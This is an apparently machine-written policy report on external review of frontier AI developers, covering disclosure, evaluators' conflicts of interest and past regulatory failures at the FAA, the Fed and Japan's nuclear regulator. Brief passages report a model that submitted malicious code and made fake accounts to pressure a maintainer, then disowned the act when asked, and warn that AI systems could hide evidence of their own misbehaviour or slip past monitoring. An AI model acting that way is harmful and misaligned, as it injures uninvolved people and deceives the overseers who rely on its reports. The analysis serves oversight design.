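The reviewer needs to know that every developer has a score, but doesn't need the power to demand anything. Without that knowledge, a developer with a bad score can stay silent much more safely, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose 50 of 100 developers run a certain test, 40 get good results and publish them, and 10 get bad results and say nothing. The reviewer sees 60 silent developers, of whom only one in six is hiding a bad result. If only 10 of the 100 had run the test and two had hidden bad results, that share would fall to about 2%. A reviewer could hardly object to a release on that basis. But with a list of every test each developer had run, the reviewer could see which results were missing.

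The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's reports. Readers can see from a marked redaction that something is missing, but they can't tell from the report when evidence was never included, as in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, provided the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which the public cannot check.

Even a marked redaction needn't count heavily against a company. Grossman and Milgrom's result assumes that a company loses nothing by showing the evidence. If disclosure would help a rival, a company with good results may also stay silent, so readers can't assume the worst. METR saw the redacted material, so readers can use its conclusions instead of guessing at Anthropic's reasons, but they have to trust METR.

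### Why logs matter more than answers

A developer's answer to a question gives a reviewer one fact about something they thought to ask about, while a complete log can also reveal things they didn't. If a company's records list 12 runs of a safety test and its report mentions 9, a reviewer can ask for the other three, and a refusal would be suspicious. Full access to documents works in a similar way, because a reviewer reading an email about one test may learn of another that nobody had told them about.

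Logs also help when the developer is honestly mistaken. During the eleven months of the classifier gap, Anthropic employees would presumably have told a reviewer that the classifier was working. Sceptical questions wouldn't have exposed the problem, because nobody was hiding anything, but records of what the classifier had screened might have. The same goes for the training pressure that Anthropic first called negligible.

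Reviewers who have the logs can still miss things. There may be far too many logs to read, and the company may never have recorded the crucial event. METR's *Updates* includes a warning from October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, which would make even an honest company's logs unreliable. The same page lists a short outside exercise at OpenAI that, like the one at Anthropic in March, found weaknesses in monitoring that insiders had missed.

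### Evidence the developer doesn't control

A reviewer can check more when it produces the evidence itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute and Anthropic each published an account in October.

Because the institute had run the test, it could replay the scenario and change the details. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less common. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

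Readers could compare the institute's account with Anthropic's, which they can't do when a developer holds all the records. But the institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it had some reason to emphasise the model's behaviour over its own precautions. Anthropic had some reason to emphasise the test conditions. Having both accounts makes it harder for either side to leave out something important.

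Reviewers can also work from published data, without any special access. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen, here the company's own code. METR analysed the figures before the end of the month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

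METR didn't need an office at OpenAI to calculate the sevenfold figure, and anyone can redo the calculation. But OpenAI chose which measure to publish and when, so readers can't tell whether it has other records that would suggest a different pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic took eleven weeks inside the company, and outsiders can't fully check it.

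## What happens when staff move between reviewers and developers

An evaluator who spends eleven weeks inside Anthropic learns things that would make them more useful to Anthropic as an employee. Someone who has worked at Anthropic already knows much of what an outside reviewer such as METR wants to find out. People therefore move in both directions, a pattern known as the revolving door. This gives review organizations expertise they would struggle to get any other way, but their staff may also go easy on a company they used to work for or hope to join.

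### From developers to reviewers

Several leading reviewers came from developers. According to her METR staff profile, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI, where she checked programming models for misalignment before release, and with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, whom AISI has listed as its chief scientist and research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

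Two more researchers left developers for an outside reviewer in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), Joe Benton, who led a safety team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, joined METR to investigate cases of AI systems departing from people's instructions or intentions. Engels had been stress-testing whether Google DeepMind's models behave as intended, which is similar to METR's work.

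Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. But he also writes warmly of former colleagues who are "terrified by the risks" and feel trapped in a race. A reviewer with these views seems unlikely to excuse Anthropic's strategy, though he might find it harder to blame the people he worked with. If METR asked him to assess research his own team had done, he would also be judging his own work.

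Bak-Coleman points out that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, among other companies. The report's independence checklist didn't mention his earlier job, because the Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers only evaluators who *simultaneously* work for the developer. Bak-Coleman also notes that Luke Hewitt, a former OpenAI consultant, co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o at Transluce after contributing to OpenAI's own safety document for that model.

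### From government and reviewers to developers

Elizabeth Kelly is the clearest case in the other direction. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and she left in early 2025. The Daily Beast lists her among the former Biden officials at Anthropic, along with Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Her successors now know that the job can lead to a position at a company they test, though Kelly's move doesn't show that she favoured Anthropic while in office.

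Paul Christiano has moved from developer to reviewer and back. He worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR later split, led AI safety at the US institute, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

The prospect of a job at a developer can also affect an evaluator. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that METR's team for its November assessment of Anthropic included someone who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the team was so small that one member could have considerably influenced its conclusions.

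Most counts of moves between government and the AI industry cover officials other than reviewers. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had found 98 former senior officials in the AI industry by August 3. The project, an advocacy group, confirmed their careers from professional biographies and government records. It counted chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies and investment firms as part of the industry, along with developers. Because it searched only for people who had moved, its total doesn't show what share of officials did so.

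The group regards these hires as a way for companies to buy influence. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) says the hires help the industry get everything "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". The tracker can't be used to test that claim because it records where people went, not what they decided before they moved.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers, the officials who oversee a federal agency's own use of AI. It found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. That makes the post look less like a route into the AI industry, though the group is small. Most of the people in both counts had never reviewed a frontier model, so neither count is strong evidence of how the prospect of a job affects people who do.

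### Leniency or a show of skill

Economists have two rival predictions about how a possible future job affects a reviewer's work.

On one account, reviewers go easy on a company that might hire them. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic might describe a serious weakness as minor, or accept an explanation they would have questioned from anyone else. This can happen without a bribe, because the evaluator can guess that a friendly report will make a better impression.

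The prospect of a job at a developer may make a reviewer more demanding, because companies want to hire people who are good at the job. An evaluator who finds a hole in a company's monitoring has shown that they could help close it. Companies also need people who understand the rules, and that knowledge becomes more valuable as the rules get stricter and more complicated.

To test these predictions, researchers need to know where reviewers later worked, how they had treated those employers while reviewing them, and roughly what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Nobody has collected such data for AI, but they exist for patents, credit ratings and financial regulation.

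### Patent examiners and credit analysts

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many examiners later work for law firms that file patent applications, whose clients want their applications granted. They compared how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated the same firms.

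Patent examiners granted roughly 10% to 20% more patents to their future employers. An examiner who normally approved 65 applications in 100 would approve about 72 to 78 from a future employer. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the places where they later worked, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a sign that some were weak.

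The study's main weakness is that examiners were not randomly assigned to future employers. Getting on well with a firm's lawyers might have led an examiner both to approve more of their applications and to join the firm later, even if the examiner had no job in mind when approving them. That would still be favouritism, but a cooling-off period might not prevent it.

Credit analysts show a similar pattern. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company, both in the period leading up to the move and before it.

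On average, the analysts' ratings of their future employers rose by a fraction of a notch relative to the other agency's (one notch is the step from A-minus to A). Their ratings of other companies didn't rise in the same way, so they hadn't become more generous in general. Market measures of the companies' credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. But the study covers only analysts who moved to companies they had rated, a small and unusual group. Some may have wanted to work at a company because they sincerely thought well of it.

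Kempf (2020) found evidence for both predictions in *The Job Rating Game*. She linked the careers of analysts at Moody's to the ratings they gave in the 2000s to securitised debt, which is made by bundling loans. She judged the ratings' accuracy partly by how well they held up over time.

Kempf found that analysts who later joined investment banks were generally more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time. They lost this advantage when rating securities underwritten by their future employer, but those were only a small fraction of the securities they rated. Kempf therefore warned that stopping analysts from moving to banks could make ratings less accurate overall. Her main difficulty is determining whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more accurate. Banks may simply have hired the best analysts, who would have been just as accurate without that prospect.

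### Lawyers and bank regulators

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, loses many of its lawyers to private law firms. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how aggressively the SEC pursued each case by the damages it collected relative to the losses, whether there were also criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC named the chief executive.

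Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than those who didn't, as the skill prediction implies. But the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, where contacts between the agency and private firms may be closer. Its largest gap is that it includes only cases the SEC took to court, so it would miss any case a lawyer dropped early as a favour to a future employer.

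*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large collection of public CVs to track people moving between American banks and their regulators. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was intense, although departures rose much less than arrivals. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, we would expect the opposite pattern for departures, with more staff leaving for banks when enforcement was weak.

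The study suggests that banks pay for knowledge of the rules. That gives regulators a reason to be strict, but also a less welcome reason to make rules complicated. But the study compares states and periods, and doesn't show how any one regulator treated a future employer. A few examiners could have done large favours for their future employers without changing the overall pattern.

### Why the results differ

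The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they looked at different kinds of decision.

| Study | Likely employer | Could the reviewer favour that employer directly? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Law firms filing patents | Yes, by approving their applications | More approvals for future employers |
| Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia | Companies the analyst rated | Yes, by raising their ratings | Higher ratings for future employers |
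| Kempf | Investment banks | On a small share of securities | Greater accuracy, except on the future employer's securities |
| deHaan and colleagues | Law firms defending companies | Sometimes, when the firm was on the other side | Mostly tougher enforcement |
| Lucca, Seru and Trebbi | Banks | The data can't show it | More movement when enforcement was intense |

Reviewers are more lenient when they can do a favour for a specific firm that may later hire them. A patent examiner can directly help a law firm by approving its application. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains much less from lenient enforcement, since tough enforcement brings it clients and makes a tough former prosecutor a valuable hire.

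What the employer can observe also matters. A bank can see over several years whether an analyst's ratings were accurate, so accuracy helps the analyst's career. If nobody can tell whether a judgement was right, the employer may notice only whether it was favourable.

Kempf's results are the most useful for AI because the same people showed both tendencies. The results suggest that a reviewer can be excellent in general and still biased on the case that matters most to their career, so a good record on other companies would not rule out bias.

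### Few developers and few reviewers

By this reasoning, an AI evaluator's position is more like a patent examiner's than an SEC lawyer's. Evaluators usually assess one named company at a time. The company reads the report closely, often in draft, and knows who worked on it. An evaluator who wants to leave for a developer has only a few to choose from, and the one under review may well be among them.

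Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of eventually moving to a developer, where they would earn $1.5 million a year more, about the average stock award at OpenAI. Suppose also that a harsh report would rule out a job at the company it criticised, without improving their chances elsewhere. If 100 companies were equally likely to hire them, they would have a 0.3% chance of joining each one, so a harsh report on one company would reduce their expected pay by $4,500 a year. With only five companies, the loss would be $90,000 a year.

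The calculation may overstate the pressure, because developers compete for staff. A report that annoyed Anthropic might impress OpenAI, and a sensible safety team at Anthropic might want to hire its harshest critic. But this competition may also give evaluators a reason to be harsh on one developer to please another.

The two predictions probably apply to different parts of an evaluator's work. When a METR employee found ways to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, the company could test each one and see that the employee was right. In this kind of work, being demanding is the best way for evaluators to show their skill, because if they went easy they would find fewer holes and look less capable.

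An evaluator who softens an overall risk judgement from "moderate" to "low" endangers their reputation for skill much less, because the judgement is hard to check. Yet decisions about releasing a model often depend on such judgements. An evaluator might report twenty technical flaws rigorously and still understate the overall risk they pose.

All five studies mainly concern future employers, so they apply less to people like Benton and Engels. Former employees of a developer may still own shares in it, have friends there or hold a grudge, but they also know which claims to distrust. Hiring them partly makes up for limits on talking to current employees, although confidentiality agreements may restrict what they can say.

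### Cooling-off periods

American bank supervision has a cooling-off rule that could be adapted for embedded evaluators. A senior examiner who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their final year in the job can't accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. The rule covers the people with the most influence over a bank's review and doesn't apply to junior examiners.

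A broader rule costs the evaluator much more. With the same invented numbers, a one-year wait before joining the developer they had reviewed would cost them an expected $90,000 over their career as a reviewer. A one-year wait before joining any of the five developers would cost $450,000, close to the top annual salary METR advertised. A broad rule could deter the people METR can't find enough of. But METR's researchers often work on several developers, so even a narrow rule could make them wait before joining any of those developers.

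A year is also a long time to wait before joining a developer, because knowledge of models goes out of date within months. Review organizations could make the wait easier by paying people during it, though donors might be reluctant to fund a year off for someone about to join a developer such as Anthropic.

A waiting period would also be hard to enforce. California, where METR is based, generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so METR could ask staff to promise to wait but probably couldn't enforce the promise. The rule would have to come from a law, or apply to the review instead of the employee.

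American accounting law takes the latter approach. An audit firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. The person can take the job, but the company then has to find another auditor. This rule would be awkward in AI because only a handful of organisations can review frontier models. A developer could also get rid of an inconvenient reviewer by hiring one of its staff. Limiting the rule to cases where the person had been lenient with the developer would prevent this, but nobody could establish leniency quickly.

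Cooling-off periods would also weaken the reward for showing skill, and the studies don't give a way to compare that loss with the gain from less favouritism. The loss might be larger for an evaluator whose job is to find technical flaws. The case for a cooling-off period is much stronger for someone who signs off on the overall level of risk at one developer.

### Shares, recusal and disclosure

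A ban on holding shares in the company under review, which Anthropic already favours, deals with a simpler conflict. But recruits from a private developer may find it difficult to sell their shares, because employees can often sell only when the company arranges it. Joining a reviewer could therefore mean giving the shares up. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave up his equity, according to International Business Times, but a reviewer can't rely on finding recruits willing to do that. Once a company's shares trade publicly, a ban would cost recruits much less, since they could sell at the market price.

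Recusal, in which a person steps aside from a particular decision, is less restrictive because the reviewer can still hire the person. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. This may not cover a job offer the person hasn't accepted. American officials generally have to stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job, and an AI reviewer could adopt the same rule without stopping anyone from changing jobs.

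Recusal worsens the shortage of qualified reviewers. If METR barred former Anthropic employees from Anthropic's reviews for a year, it would lose their knowledge just when that knowledge was most current. A narrower rule, like the one for cardiology panels, might let Benton suggest where to look but leave the verdict to someone else. He would take no part in any review of his own team's research.

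Disclosure is the least burdensome option. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within the 48 months before an author submits a paper. If AI reviewers followed that rule, Benton would have to mention his job at Anthropic in any review of the company until late August 2030. That seems bearable, but a four-year recusal would not be, because it would now exclude anyone who had worked at the company at almost any time since ChatGPT came out.

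But disclosure doesn't tell readers how much a conflict affected an assessment. Readers who learn that a member of METR's team was negotiating with Anthropic can trust the assessment less, but they can't tell which sentence, if any, would otherwise have been harsher. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them. The letter's minimum requirements for independence cover who owns the evaluator, its other business with developers, and payments that depend on its findings, but don't mention its employees' next jobs.

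When an analyst leaves a credit rating agency for a company they helped to rate, American law also requires the agency to review the analyst's recent work and check whether the conflict affected the rating. An AI reviewer could likewise ask a colleague to re-examine a departing evaluator's judgements about their new employer from the past year. This would hardly affect recruitment, and evaluators who knew about it would have less to gain from leniency. It would work only if the reviewer kept the evidence or the developer gave access to it again.

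Together, these problems favour narrow rules. Reviewers could require staff to disclose past jobs for several years and to recuse themselves as soon as they start discussing a job with a developer. They could also re-examine the work of anyone who leaves for a developer. They could reserve the one-year wait for people who lead a review or decide its overall conclusion, because there are few of them and their judgements are the hardest for others to check.

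### The missing career data

It is hard to say how common the problem is, because reviewers publish little about where their staff go. METR's profile *Daniel Ziegler* lists three years at OpenAI before Ziegler led METR's agent research. It describes Ziegler as "no longer affiliated with METR", but doesn't include what came next. The profile *Josh Jacobson* similarly lists earlier work for Anthropic but no later employer. They may have gone anywhere, including to another safety nonprofit. Anyone studying whether staff favour future employers would need to know where they went.

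Nobody has published a breakdown of where staff go after leaving METR, Apollo or the government institutes, though such records are possible. Fortune (2026) published figures from the data firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Besides where departing staff went, researchers would need to know who worked on each review, what each person originally concluded, and when any job talks began. Early drafts would be especially helpful, since an evaluator might soften a finding before publication. Reviewers could give this information to an outside researcher in confidence, because few employees would want their job applications made public.

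Even complete records might not show for years whether hoping for a job biases evaluators. Suppose unbiased evaluators reach a favourable conclusion 70% of the time, and evaluators hoping for a job do so 80% of the time. A study would need about 290 conclusions from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards. Patent examiners make that many decisions quickly, but METR publishes only a few company reviews a year. Researchers could get a larger sample by counting individual objections and checking which ones the developer later conceded, but that would mostly measure technical findings, where favouritism is least likely.

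## Past reviewers who deferred to the firms they reviewed

Nobody has yet investigated in detail how an outside reviewer of frontier AI came to defer to a developer. Regulators of aircraft, banks and nuclear plants have existed for much longer. After their worst failures, investigators questioned the people responsible and often read their internal emails, so the public knows a good deal about what those regulators knew and why they didn't act on it.

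### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

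The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The fullest account of how it did so is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic committee staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

The FAA can't check every part of a new airliner itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", who were supposed to act for the FAA when they did this work. The agency meant to keep new and safety-critical features for its own staff. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw the representatives had about 45 people, including only six senior engineers.

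The FAA relied on Boeing to explain how MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, might fail, and Boeing left out a lot. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf knew about the test. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

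In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives agreed to the plan. Boeing later told the committee in a letter that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the letter didn't mention the plan to describe the software differently to outsiders. Boeing also had money at stake, because it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX.

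In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The FAA's test pilots knew about it because the change affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell the officials responsible for pilot training or the office overseeing Boeing.

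The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that both had followed the established certification process. An audit that checked only whether they had followed that process might have cleared the 737 MAX. This is a worrying precedent for AI audits that check only whether a developer followed its own procedures.

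### What the FAA knew after the first crash

The FAA's best chance to overrule Boeing came after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to the MCAS software, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

The FAA said it didn't have enough data to justify grounding the 737 MAX. The risk over a few months was also much smaller than the lifetime figure, since few of the planned aircraft were flying yet. But the FAA no longer relied on Boeing to know that MCAS was dangerous. It had its own estimate and the legal power to ground the planes, and it chose to wait. It grounded them three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

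The FAA also didn't always listen to the experts it had. A former FAA engineer told the committee that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries on an earlier Boeing plane, the 787. Managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against a container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA then required the container the engineer had proposed.

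In a later survey of FAA safety staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to taking "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. Just over half of the respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

### Delegation after the 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each representative individually and check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates work on critical features. The act also forbids managers from interfering with representatives, who can speak to the FAA directly.

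These rules address several of the failures over MCAS. But Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" an FAA simulator test of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. In February 2021, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) was still pressing the FAA to implement the new law.

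The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some planes, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. As of June 2026, the inspector general's office still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One concerns how to certify new technology in an updated version of an old aircraft, which was the problem with MCAS.

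### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners, like those Amodei cited, working inside several of the biggest banks. They could demand documents and press for changes, and they regularly talked to the banks' staff.

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what its supervisors could learn from the financial crisis. Beim (2014) later described the project to the Senate. According to Common Dreams (2014), Beim wrote in his initially confidential report that some people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less aggressive in looking for problems. Managers sought consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. One supervisor said he had seen capture set in within three weeks.

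Bloomberg News quotes a further finding that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed a "non-confrontational style" would help them do their jobs. The examiners thought they needed the bankers' goodwill to get information, even though they had a legal right to it. METR has no such right at Anthropic, so it presumably has more reason to worry about keeping Anthropic's goodwill.

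Beim's interviewees disagreed about what caused the deference. Some blamed a lack of seniority and training, CU Times (2014) reports. Examiners also found it demoralising when a bank complained about them and their managers didn't back them up. The Federal Reserve (2010) also pointed to limited capacity. Its review praised the New York Fed's handling of the crisis but found that staff had put off important supervision of individual banks to manage it.

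This evidence comes mainly from people looking back after a disaster, and it doesn't compare resident examiners with visiting ones. It shows that some examiners working inside banks deferred to them, but it can't show how much of that deference came from working there.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

After Beim's report, the New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014.

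One recording concerned a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some of its shares in a subsidiary, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. The senior Fed supervisor at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". Examiners questioned Goldman about it, but afterwards one of them worried that seeming too critical might discourage the bank from disclosing similar deals. The Fed was softening its message to protect its access to information, even though the law gave it that access.

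Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superior pressed her to change this finding, and she refused. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months. It rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a policy. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right.

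The recordings are unusually direct evidence of how examiners talked about a bank when they thought nobody outside was listening, though Segarra chose what to record and, as a new examiner, may have been wrong when she disagreed with experienced colleagues. The opening statement in *Senate Hearing 113-570* described former employees' reports of internal struggles and undervalued expertise on the teams at Goldman and JPMorgan. At that November 2014 hearing, Dudley defended his examiners and described the changes the New York Fed had made since Beim's report.

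The Federal Reserve also moved more decisions about the largest banks to a committee led from Washington, so the people closest to a bank had less control over the outcome. An AI reviewer could do the same by leaving the conclusion to colleagues outside the developer.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. Bank examiners didn't need rare expertise to recognise either risk.

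The Federal Reserve Board (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did find problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

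In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed its interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They had begun preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

KQED reports that the review partly blamed rule changes in 2019, which spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a cultural shift towards less assertive supervision. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. In effect, examiners had to prove that the bank was unsafe, while the bank kept operating as before. By contrast, when Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, the company had to show that the drug was safe before selling it.

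Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review and admitted that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). Barr had some interest in blaming the 2019 changes, since his predecessor had overseen them. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (bankregblog) calls the conclusions about this change of stance the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous". The late findings and the unfinished agreement are firmer evidence, because they don't depend on staff's memories of the mood.

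Barr promised faster and more forceful supervision, but in late 2025 his successor, Michelle Bowman, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and planned to cut staff in the Board's supervision division by about 30%.

### Japan's nuclear regulator and TEPCO

On March 11, 2011, a huge earthquake and tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant lost the electricity it needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down.

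Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, whose ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors and two lawyers. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), as regulatory capture.

The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* says in its summary that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prepare, but never gave the company specific instructions. Regulators also told power companies that they needn't plan for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write the justification.

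NISA already knew what a tsunami at site level would do, so it could have demanded protection against flooding even though it lacked some information. It relied on TEPCO for estimates of how high a tsunami might be. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height its defences were designed for, but it gave NISA that figure only four days before the disaster.

The regulators had reasons to avoid stricter rules. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials had long assured the public that the plants were safe. Stricter rules might have suggested that they weren't, and could have helped people who were suing to close them. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had "deliberately postponed decisions", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

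beSpacific's *Report* quotes the commission's view that the root causes were organisational and regulatory systems, more than any individual's competence. Yet the commission also criticised the regulators' lack of expertise. These findings are compatible, since a ministry that regularly moves its staff between jobs can leave capable people without the experience to challenge an engineer from the power company.

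Japanese courts were more forgiving about what TEPCO could have foreseen. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on charges of professional negligence. A criminal court needs stronger proof than a regulator does, so the acquittals don't excuse NISA. Still, the tsunami estimates looked less certain in 2008 than after the disaster.

Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The authority's officials generally can't return to jobs that promote the industry. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because the operator couldn't rule out an active fault beneath it. The authority didn't have to prove that the fault was active.

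### Missing skill, missing information and unwillingness to act

| Decision | Missing skill | Missing information | Unwillingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA certifies the MAX, 2017 | Few senior engineers in the office overseeing Boeing | Key officials didn't know about the redesign or the slow pilot response | Staff described pressure from industry, and managers had sided with Boeing in other disputes |
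| FAA lets the MAX keep flying, 2018–19 | Not a likely explanation | Some gaps, but the FAA had its own crash estimate | It waited for Boeing's fix |
| New York Fed before the 2008 crisis | Some examiners lacked training and seniority | Examiners had legal access but relied on goodwill | Deference to banks and weakened findings |
| Fed supervises Silicon Valley Bank, 2020–23 | Supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable the bank was | Not a likely explanation | They kept gathering evidence and delayed enforcement |
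| NISA supervises Fukushima, 2006–11 | The commission found too little expertise | TEPCO held back its highest tsunami estimate | NISA knew of the danger and gave no specific instructions |

Missing information mattered most in the certification of the MAX. If the right FAA officials had known about the ten-second response and the redesign, they would probably have asked harder questions about MCAS. In the other four decisions, the regulator knew enough to act but didn't.

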